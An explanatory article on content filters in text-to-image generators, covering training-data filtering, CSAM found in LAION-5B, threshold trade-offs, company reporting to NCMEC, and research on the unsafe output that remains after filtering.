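# Content filtering in text-to-image generators and the harmful images that remain

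## How image generators work and where a filter can act

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces an image from a written request. Many generators can also edit a photo that the user uploads. The prompt is the request plus any uploaded image. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its products generate 4 billion images a week. One of its models can produce a low-quality image in six seconds.

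Most makers of image generators prohibit at least some sexual, violent, hateful or deceptive images, and they enforce the prohibition with filters. A filter may be a list of words, but more often it is a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category. Filters act at different points, depending on how the generator produces the image.

### From a prompt to a picture

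Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, uses the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" as the worked example in its tutorial *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*. The tutorial uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released in 2022.

The text encoder runs first, splitting the prompt into words and pieces of words and turning them into numbers that guide the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 these numbers fill a table of 77 rows and 768 columns, according to *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025).

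The program then fills a small grid with random numbers, called noise. The grid represents the picture in compressed form, at an eighth of its width and height, so a picture 512 pixels square starts as a 64 by 64 grid. A second network, the denoiser, takes the grid and the encoded prompt and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and passes the cleaner grid back to the denoiser. The tutorial repeats this 25 times.

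In each round the denoiser makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + 7.5 × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The multiplier, 7.5 here, sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. After the last round, a decoder expands the grid into the full picture of an astronaut on a horse. When a user uploads a photo for editing, an encoder first compresses it into the same kind of grid, and the process starts from there.

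The compression saves computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of the data in a digital image describes detail that nobody notices, yet earlier models spent hundreds of days of processor time learning it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current generator that still has the same three parts, though each is much larger or more refined. Its text encoder is now a model that understands both text and images, and it accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 words and word-pieces.

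Some generators work differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. A single network handles text, sound and images. This difference matters little for most filters, because a check on the prompt or the finished image works the same way however the image is generated.

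The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the random grid changes. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) write the generator as a function, x = M(p, z), where p is the prompt, z the starting noise and x the image. A new z gives a different astronaut on a different horse, but a programmer who reuses the same z and prompt gets the same picture again.

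This complicates safety testing, because the same prompt can produce an acceptable image on one attempt and a prohibited one on another. If a prompt produces a prohibited image with probability r on each attempt, the chance of at least one such image in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1%, a tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a hundred attempts will produce at least one prohibited image about 63% of the time.

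### Learning from captioned images

During training, the denoiser receives a compressed picture mixed with a known amount of random noise and estimates that noise, using the picture's caption as a guide. The training algorithm then adjusts the denoiser's parameters to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. Over hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, the denoiser learns which shapes and textures go with which words.

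Much of this material comes from the open web. *LAION-5B* (2022) presents a public dataset that many generators have drawn on. It starts from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and collects images that have alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for screen readers or for when an image fails to load. It discards image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. These checks are lenient and let through the range of material found on the web, including pornography.

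Alt-text also makes poor captions. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training generators efficiently, describes it as often short and underspecified, and sometimes wrong. The paper compares three small, identical models, one trained on brief captions, one on detailed machine-written captions and one on an even mix. The detailed captions gave the best images. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) reports using another model to rewrite most of the captions in its training set of 137 million image-caption pairs, drawn partly from LAION's web images. It also reports filtering out material that is "not safe for work" (NSFW), the industry's loose label for nudity, pornography and sometimes gore. The Qwen Team runs an NSFW filter too, one of eight filters in the first stage of its data pipeline. The others deal with problems such as corrupted files, duplicates and images turned on their side.

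### Five places to intervene

A maker can act on the training data, the model, the prompt, the finished image or the account.

A training-data filter removes images before the model learns from them, as OpenAI did for its 2022 generator DALL·E 2. After training, the maker can change the model's parameters by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of images) so that it draws certain things badly or not at all. A prompt check tests the request before generation starts, and an output check, like the one that came with Stable Diffusion, tests the finished picture before the user sees it.

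Account controls apply to users rather than individual pictures. A maker can suspend users or limit who may generate images. For example, in January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported that the move followed condemnation of Grok's use to make sexualized images of real women and children.

A maker's control at each point depends on how it releases the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's website, app or programming interface, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and alter them.

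The table compares the safeguards of a recent closed model with those of a recent open-weight model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the closed model in September, lists its safeguards. Black Forest Labs lists those of the open-weight model on the download page *FLUX.2 [dev]*. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, in November, and Black Forest Labs has released FLUX 3, which reached the EU market on 16 July according to the company's regulatory summary (2026). In the table, CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

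| Point | Closed: ChatGPT Images | Open-weight: FLUX.2 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Classifiers reduce explicit material | Filters remove several kinds of NSFW material and known CSAM |
| Model | One mode of the earlier Images 2.0 learned to turn a prohibited request into a permitted picture | Several rounds of fine-tuning suppress certain concepts |
| Prompt | A language model refuses some requests; a second model checks text and uploads | The download includes a filter; the licence requires filters or manual review |
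| Finished image | The second model also checks each picture before display | Same filter and same licence terms |
| Account | OpenAI suspends some accounts after repeated misuse | No accounts for downloaded copies; the maker sends takedown requests to services that misuse the model |

The right-hand column is nearly as full as the left, but the two differ greatly in practice because different people operate the lower rows. OpenAI runs its prompt and output checks on its own servers, where users can't switch them off and the company can tighten them quickly. With FLUX.2 [dev], whoever downloads the model decides whether the filter runs. The licence requires them to use one, and *FLUX.2 [dev]* says the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they do. It can contact only the deployers it knows about, and the same page counted more than 223,000 downloads in a single month.

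In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs acknowledges that others can deploy its open models without its oversight, in some cases on consumer hardware, and that it cannot withdraw every copy if a flaw is found later. Only the safeguards the maker built in through the training data and the parameters reliably remain in a downloaded model, and any other safeguard depends on the person running it.

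The distinction is between releases, so one company can make both kinds. Black Forest Labs also offers a hosted model, FLUX.2 [pro]. It filters prompts, uploads and finished images for this model, partly with tools from Microsoft and the moderation company Hive, and it can ban users.

### What counts as harmful

A filter needs a definition of "harmful", which comes from the maker's policy and is usually divided into categories. The tests in OpenAI's card cover sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political images, abuse and wrongdoing, and a miscellaneous group that includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. The filters on Black Forest Labs' hosted services cover sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and self-harm. Developers who use those services can adjust the gore filter, so a game studio's tool may allow a bloody battlefield scene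 that another developer's tool blocks.

Deceptive images and images of real people cannot be judged from the picture alone. A deceptive image may show something unobjectionable, such as two politicians shaking hands, and cause harm because people believe the meeting took place. Judging an image of a real person requires knowing who it shows and whether that person consented. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, so the same picture of an invented person would fall outside this category. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* includes generated pictures in the category, alongside hidden-camera footage.

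Makers set different limits on what their generators can produce, and they change those limits. In January 2026, for example, xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account on the social network X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That rule applied in every country, but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reported that a companion rule, on generating images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, applied only where such images are illegal. The Tatva, an Indian news site, noted that users could still produce sexualized images of imaginary characters. By August xAI's written policy prohibited "undressing or nudifying real persons" outright, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

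One of those January rules went beyond the law in many places, and the other only followed it. Creţu and colleagues note that laws around the world already criminalize photographic AI-generated CSAM that reproduces the likeness of real children, while the legal status of fictional depictions such as drawings differs from country to country. Some company commitments depend directly on the law. Black Forest Labs, for example, promises in its *Responsible AI Development Policy* to moderate unlawful content on its hosted service "when law requires". A maker may therefore prohibit a lawful image, or permit one that is unlawful where the user lives. A filter fails when it lets through an image that the policy prohibits, but if an image that the policy permits goes on to hurt someone, that is a failure of the policy.

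### Measuring a filter

A classifier gives each item a score, and the system treats the item as harmful if the score is above a threshold that the maker chooses. Suppose that 1,000 attempts by users produce 1,000 images, of which 50 are harmful under the maker's policy. An output check scores each image from 0 to 1, and the maker compares a threshold of 0.8 with one of 0.4.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.4 |
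|---|---|---|
| Harmful images blocked, of 50 | 35 | 47 |
| Recall | 70% | 94% |
| False positives, of 950 harmless images | 10 | 95 |
| Harmful images that reach a user | 15 | 3 |
| Residual rate, of 1,000 attempts | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. A false positive is a harmless item that it blocks. The residual rate is the share of all attempts in a stated test that end with a prohibited image reaching the user. Lowering the threshold stops 12 more harmful images but also blocks 85 more harmless ones. A maker might accept that trade for CSAM but not for gore.

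When harmful images are rarer, the lower threshold blocks more harmless images for each harmful one it catches. If only 5 of the 1,000 images were harmful, it would still block about 100 harmless images and catch fewer than 5 harmful ones.

Recall and residual rate are easily confused, but one can worsen while the other improves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports both for a test with prompts the company wrote to provoke prohibited images. In standard mode the generator produced 3,112 images, of which an automated grader judged 685 to violate policy. The prompt and output checks together caught 658 of these, a recall of 96.1%. The 27 they missed were 0.9% of all the images generated, which is the residual rate. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, recall was lower, at 87.5%. The residual rate was about the same, at 0.8% (58 of 6,944 images), because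 a much smaller share of the model's images violated policy before filtering.

Ordinary users rarely write prompts like those in the test, so the true rate in everyday use is surely much lower than either residual rate, and multiplying 0.9% by 4 billion images a week would give a meaningless figure. But even at a rate of one in a million, users would see 4,000 prohibited images every week.

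## Removing harmful images from the training data

A training-data filter runs once, before the model is trained, while later checks must run on every picture. The idea is that a model trained on few gory images should draw gore badly.

### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

In 2022 OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it filtered the data for DALL·E 2, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content, partly because some users would ask for such images and partly because it feared that an unfiltered model might produce them in response to innocuous prompts.

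OpenAI staff first wrote a specification of each category. They gathered a few hundred examples per category, some that fit and some that didn't, and trained a classifier on them. A few hundred images cannot represent the variety of the internet, so they then used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which images people label next. They used two versions, one to reduce false positives and one to reduce false negatives.

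To reduce false positives, the team set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged nearly every harmful image along with many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the team could train the classifier on its mistakes, and the labellers had to look at fewer disturbing pictures. But this method can't find harmful images that the classifier scores as safe, because nobody looks at those.

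To reduce misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled images, and tested each version on the rest. The classifier repeatedly missed some harmful images. A program searched the unlabelled data for images that looked similar to these, and people labelled the results. The search has to start from a labelled harmful image, so it could still miss kinds of harmful images unlike any in the labelled set.

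Finally, OpenAI ran the classifier over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall. It reasoned that it could later fine-tune the model on good images that the filter had removed, whereas making a model forget something is much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its policy. Users would not tolerate an output check that blocked mostly acceptable images, but each false positive in a training-data filter removes only one picture among hundreds of millions.

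To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, another of its image generators, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic material when users requested it. OpenAI published no rates, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

### Fewer women in the data

As a side effect, filtering worsened a gender imbalance in GLIDE's images. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost exclusively men.

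OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter for sexual content would remove more pictures of women. The classifier may also have been biased, making it more likely to score a picture of a woman as sexual.

The filter examined only images, but each image had a caption, so OpenAI could measure the filter's effect by counting words in the captions. The filter cut the number of captions containing "woman" by 14% and the number containing "man" by 6%. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have ended up with about 48% of their combined total. That is a small shift compared with the near disappearance of female chief executives. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but the losses may have been much larger than average in some kinds of picture, or the model may have exaggerated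 the imbalance in its training data.

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight during training. It explained the method with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 500 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cat photos and three-quarters of the dog photos. A model trained on the remaining 250 cat photos and 125 dog photos would probably draw about twice as many cats as dogs.

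To find the right weights, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets. For each image, this classifier estimates the probability that it came from one dataset or the other, and the weight is the ratio:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Dogs make up half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones. A dog photo is 1.5 times as likely to come from the unfiltered sample as from the filtered one, so its weight is 1.5. Cats make up half of the unfiltered photos and two thirds of the filtered ones, so a cat photo's weight is 0.75. Each dog photo now counts twice as much as each cat photo, and the two groups have equal influence on the model, since 125 dogs × 1.5 and 250 cats × 0.75 both equal 187.5.

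If this second classifier learned the filter's exact rule, it would give all the surviving images the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple model, so that it would recognize broad kinds of picture, such as "dog", without predicting which individual pictures the filter would reject.

The correction worked fairly well. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples of bias that the team had found. The weighted counts of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original levels. But the correction aimed only to match the original data, and the model trained on that data had also drawn mostly male executives. Reweighting gives the remaining images more influence on training but can't restore the ones that the filter removed.

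For its next generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the subcategories it cared most about, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. It also left more borderline material in the training data, and so more for the later checks to catch.

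### Stable Diffusion tightens its filter, then loosens it

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, made a similar retreat within a few weeks in late 2022. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset published by the non-profit LAION. LAION also supplies a classifier that gives each image an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers removed every image that scored above 0.1, a threshold that Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* describes as conservative.

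Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the strict filtering to users on the chat service Discord, saying the company could not let its model generate both children and pornography because that was a recipe for disaster (Fortune, 2022). The company chose to remove the pornography, and some users accused it of censorship. Creţu and colleagues later studied the other option, filtering out images of children.

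Others noticed that the new model generated poor images of people. Stability AI conceded in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", although pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. A portrait or a beach photo can easily score above 0.1 without being pornographic.

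For version 2.1 the developers took the 2.0 model and trained it for another 55,000 steps with the old threshold, then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98. In effect they did what OpenAI had described, filtering strictly first and putting harmless images back later. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content and that the model drew anatomy and hands better. The extra training may account for some of that improvement. A threshold of 0.98 is very loose, since a picture the classifier scored at 0.97 stayed in the data.

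### Known abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION had run its own filters before it released LAION-5B, including some meant to catch CSAM. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, showed that the filters had missed some CSAM.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) relied mainly on hash matching to find child sexual abuse material. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file to identify it. Child protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and anyone with access to a list can compare hashes without looking at the images. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or compressed copies, because it depends on how the image looks. Neither kind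 can find abuse images that have not yet been identified and added to a list.

To get past that limit, Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to those that had matched. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the study found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organizations validated 1,008. LAION took the dataset offline.

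The count of 1,008 is a tiny fraction of the dataset's more than 5.8 billion entries, but it is probably too low. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that Thiel examined about 32 million entries, roughly half of one percent of the total, and that the researchers thought their figure was likely "a significant undercount". 404 Media noted that he had started with links that LAION's classifier had already marked as unsafe. Those links were the most likely to lead to such material, so the result can't simply be scaled up to the whole dataset.

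To make the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION did its own search. Two child protection organizations gave it 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied the hashes of the images he had found. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its entire dataset in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a link (LAION, 2024).

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
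| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

LAION says the dataset contained at most 2,236 links to CSAM known to its partners, and that many of the links are probably dead because those organizations work to get such images taken down. It also says the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links.

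Its own numbers make that conclusion look too strong. The two organizations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's short list. Some of those may have been suspected images that nobody confirmed. Still, LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies of known images. About half of what it removed came from an audit that had used broader methods on a small part of the data. Nobody appears to have applied those methods to the rest, so the true number is unknown.

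LAION seems to have recognized the problem, because it removed material that no list had identified in addition to the 2,236 links. Nearly all the matched images had "unsafe" scores above 0.99, so for the main version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed every entry that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in its text, about 65 million entries or 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter version, meant to remove most NSFW images of any kind, drops every entry that scored above 0.45, about 176 million or 3.0%. LAION also concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep CSAM out of data collected from the web, and it recommended adding hash lists.

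Those scores suggest that both of Stability AI's thresholds, 0.1 and the looser 0.98, would have excluded most of the known abuse images from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, though not necessarily all. In its log of the work, LAION noted 92 suspected images that scored below 0.95.

Removing links from LAION-5B doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded or the models already trained on them. The dataset consists of links, and anyone who trains a model on it first has to download the images. The Stanford report argued that a person who had done so, even in late 2023, would possess thousands of illegal images. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that such a dataset is hard to clean or withdraw because no central authority hosts the images. LAION let people compare their copy with the new list and delete anything not on it. The comparison doesn't reveal which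 links led to suspected CSAM, because LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time.

It is harder to tell how much so few images affect a model. The Stanford report says that they "likely" have some influence, and it describes repeated copies of the same image as a particular concern because they reinforce pictures of specific victims.

In 2022, OpenAI found its image generator copying harmless images that were repeated in the training data. When the company generated pictures for 50,000 prompts taken from its training captions, a few hundred were near copies of training images. Almost all were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the data. The company then removed duplicates throughout the dataset, which deleted almost a quarter of it. A model trained on the remainder reproduced no training images in the same test, and human judges slightly preferred its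 pictures. Removing duplicates therefore protects people whose photos appear many times in the data.

### What companies found in 2025 and 2026

Since the Stanford audit, large developers have begun to report what they find. In the United States the reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them on to law enforcement. NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

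Most of the increase came from one company scanning its training data, so those figures don't show that AI-generated abuse images had multiplied twentyfold. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon. In January 2026 an Amazon spokesperson said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Amazon had compared data from outside sources, nearly all of it from the public web, with hashes of known abuse images. It had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives.

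In a letter of 22 April to Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating the company's reports, Amazon (2026) said its scans had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

For every confirmed image, the scan flagged about 250 others, as can happen when harmful images are very rare. This was defensible as a way of cleaning training data, since Amazon removed everything it had flagged before training, and losing a million harmless images from a huge collection does little damage. Amazon's mistake was to send the same results to NCMEC without checking them first. The reports contained nothing that investigators could act on, as an NCMEC official told Bloomberg. By August, Amazon had people confirm matches from the public web before it reported them, and it included each image's web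 address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had also found possible CSAM, which they reported. Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. In January the NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as "a handful", but in March NCMEC counted more than 12,000 such reports of CSAM in training data. It did not say which companies had sent them or explain the discrepancy.

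None of these counts can be turned into a rate. Amazon, for instance, didn't state in its letter how many images it scanned. Its 4,376 confirmed images might come from a hundred million or from many billions, and the share of abuse images would be far higher in the first case. The counts also leave out abuse images that aren't on the hash lists.

### What outsiders can check

Makers now disclose less about this stage than OpenAI did in 2022. In its September 2026 safety document for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI gives data filtering one short paragraph. The company says it filters rigorously, reduces personal information, and uses safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive material. It doesn't give the thresholds, the share of images it removed or the error rates. The document is more specific about later safeguards, giving the rate of prohibited images in nine categories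 to a hundredth of a percent.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed cases, but doesn't say how many. It adds that US law forbids testing models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. A developer therefore can't check its filter by prompting the model for such images.

The most useful figure would be the filter's recall, which neither OpenAI's accounts nor Amazon's letter includes. Recall is hard to measure because someone has to find the harmful images the filter missed. If one in 100,000 images in a filtered dataset of 500 million were harmful, 5,000 harmful images would remain, but a reviewer who looked at 10,000 images chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none. A maker could improve the odds by searching near known examples, as OpenAI did in 2022, but an outsider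 without the data cannot search at all.

Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. LAION cites this in favour of open datasets, because anyone can inspect them and report problems, whereas the makers of closed models, and of many open-weight ones, don't disclose their data. The argument holds for detection, but publishing the dataset also gave the links to anyone who wanted them. Thiel told Bloomberg that there are "always some errors" in removing CSAM from training data, and that companies should be more open about how they gather and analyse it. There is no public evidence that the undisclosed datasets were any cleaner than LAION-5B before they were filtered.

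## What a model trained on filtered data can still produce

OpenAI compared two GLIDE models in 2022 but published no rates, so it remained unclear how much a training-data filter achieves. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison and gives the numbers. It came out in May, and a revised version in November added further experiments.

### Seven copies of one model

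The researchers trained seven copies of PRX, a small generator with 1.2 billion parameters (FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion). The copies had the same design and text encoder and trained for 100,000 steps each, so they differed only in their training images.

A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of 7.94 million captioned images, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. The researchers trained one copy of the model without the flagged images and another on all the images. For two more copies, they repeated flagged images until these made up 5% of one training set and 9.6% of the other. They trained the last three copies on smaller sets.

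Each copy then generated 10,000 images, one per prompt. A thousand of the prompts were ordinary requests. The researchers chose the other 9,000, a thousand for each category, to elicit harmful images. Many of these prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts. The researchers used LlavaGuard to assess the generated images.

| Unsafe share of training set | Images in set | Unsafe images, with repeats | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harm-seeking prompts | Ordinary prompts |
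|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 million | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,000 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Removing every flagged image cut unsafe output by about a fifth, from 20.6% to 16.6%. To test whether this was chance, the researchers trained five versions of each of these two models from different random starting points. The unfiltered versions averaged 21.8% and the filtered ones 17.7%, and every filtered version had a lower average than every unfiltered one. (In the published grid of results, the first row and first column hold the same five values for both kinds of model. Some entries are probably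 copying errors, but too few to eliminate the difference.) But the filtered versions ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, so a difference of two or three points between single models may be due to chance.

On ordinary prompts, every copy had a rate of about 1%, which Friedrich and colleagues attributed to classifier error. This result doesn't support OpenAI's earlier fear that innocuous prompts could produce graphic images, but a test of a thousand prompts is too small to reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred thousand images.

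In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues misleadingly described the 20.6% as a "17-fold amplification" of the 1.2% in the training data. The filtered model reached 16.6% with no flagged images, so the flagged images account for only about 4 points, a little over three times their share of the data. Even that ratio means little, because nine in ten of the prompts sought harmful images. On ordinary prompts, the unfiltered model's rate was 0.9%, lower than the share of unsafe images in its training data.

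### Proportion and count

A bigger dataset with the same share of unsafe images contains more of them, so the researchers held either dataset size or the number of unsafe images fixed while changing the other.

Three of the sets are 1.2% unsafe but contain 96,000, 12,000 and 1,200 unsafe images. Unsafe output rose slightly as the count fell, and the researchers suspect that the smallest set had too little variety to train a good model. Two sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among 7.9 million images and the other among 1 million. Unsafe output was 20.6% with the larger set and 26.2% with the smaller one. At this scale, the proportion matters more than the count, so a filter that removes a given share of the unsafe images should help as much with 8 million images as with 1 million. Adding safe images should help too.

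Every model processed 25.6 million images during training (100,000 steps of 256 images), so a model with a smaller dataset processed each image more often. The model with 1 million images processed each one about 26 times, against about 3 times for the model with the larger set. It processed unsafe images about 2.5 million times in total, compared with about 310,000 for the other model. The cause could therefore be either the proportion of unsafe images or the total number of exposures to them. To separate the two, the researchers trained another model on a set that was 0.6% unsafe and then doubled its training time. Its rate stayed near 18.4%, whereas doubling the proportion added 1.6 points. This favours proportion as the cause, but the evidence is a single model and a small difference.

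The number of training images does matter for imitating a specific person or artist. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that generators begin to imitate a particular face or art style after training on 200 to 600 images of it. The smallest of the seven sets in *No Safe Dose* had 1,200 unsafe images, so that study can't show whether a similar minimum exists for a category such as violence.

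Friedrich and colleagues summarize their results with a curve, where p is the unsafe percentage of the training set:

unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The curve rises steeply at first and levels off near 27%. It reaches half its total rise when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe. If the curve is right, a filter that cuts unsafe images from 10% to 5% achieves much less than one that cuts them from 1% to almost nothing. The curve fits the data, but the researchers fitted its four adjustable numbers to only four different proportions of unsafe images, so the exact halfway point is not very reliable.

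Friedrich and colleagues also conclude from the curve that "uncurated web data" already has half of the possible effect. But their main training images came from other image generators rather than the web, and most were made by FLUX, Black Forest Labs' model family. The company says it filters several kinds of nude and pornographic material out of its training data, so its models' images are poor evidence of what the web contains.

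Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing for the study. The company has an interest in the subject, since it advertises that its FLUX.2 models showed less than a tenth as many serious vulnerabilities as other leading open-weight models. The finding that filtering works without drawbacks suits a company that filters, though the finding that much unsafe output remains does not. The researchers have released their models and labels to other researchers, who can check both findings.

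### What remains at zero

The researchers use the term "floor" for the rate of harmful images that remains after filtering. They measured it under several conditions, always after a filter had removed everything it flagged from the training set.

| Filtered training set and model | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard flagged nothing (the standard case) | 16.6% |
| None of four classifiers flagged anything | 13.6% |
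| Real photos that LlavaGuard did not flag | 23.1% |
| Standard set, with the text encoder CLIP | 14.7% |
| Standard set, with the safety-trained encoder Safe-CLIP | 9.6% |
| Standard case, after fine-tuning on safe images | 25.3% |

Unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed are unlikely to explain most of the floor. When the researchers checked the standard set with three more classifiers, a majority of the three flagged only 1% of the images. The researchers also tried keeping only the images that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed another 15% of the data, but unsafe output fell by only 3 percentage points. When they compared smaller sets of equal size, the stricter filter lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, from 15.3% to 13.8%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

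A model trained on 1.5 million real web photos had a higher rate, 23.1%, which suggests that the floor isn't just a quirk of training on generated images. The smaller number of photos doesn't explain the increase, because a model trained on about half as many generated images had a rate of 15.3%. Greater realism may explain it, if a classifier is more likely to label a realistic picture of a wound as violent. The researchers trained no model on the unfiltered photos, so they can't say how much filtering would help a company that trains on web data.

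The measured rate of unsafe images that remain after filtering also depends on the classifier. On the same images from the standard filtered model, the other three classifiers gave rates of 9.2%, 9.2% and 19.3%. All four gave the filtered model a lower rate than the unfiltered one, so the comparison is more reliable than any single rate. "Unsafe" here means only that an image falls into a category covered by a classifier's rules. These categories include disasters and weapons, which many model makers' policies allow.

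Poor image quality may account for part of the floor. A quarter of the way through training, the filtered model's rate was about 33%, twice its final level, though it is very unlikely to have learned more about violence by then than by the end. In another experiment, the researchers noticed that badly distorted images triggered LlavaGuard. The finished models produce much better images than half-trained ones, but they are still small and their images are imperfect.

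### A text encoder trained for safety

In May, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the harmful images that remain after filtering to the text encoder, which had been trained separately on unfiltered web data. They based this on a test with Safe-CLIP, an encoder that Poppi, Poppi and colleagues made by further training CLIP (*Safe-CLIP*, 2023). Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP as their text encoder.

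The training data consisted of 165,000 groups of four items: a harmless caption, an unsafe version of it, and an image for each. Training moved the encoder's numbers for each unsafe caption towards the original CLIP's numbers for the harmless version. The aim was for the encoder to ignore the unsafe part of a request and keep the rest. Training also kept the numbers for harmless captions close to their old values, so an existing generator can use the new encoder without retraining. Replacing the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut the average unsafe score on a public set of provocative prompts from 37.1 to 16.1, according to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025).

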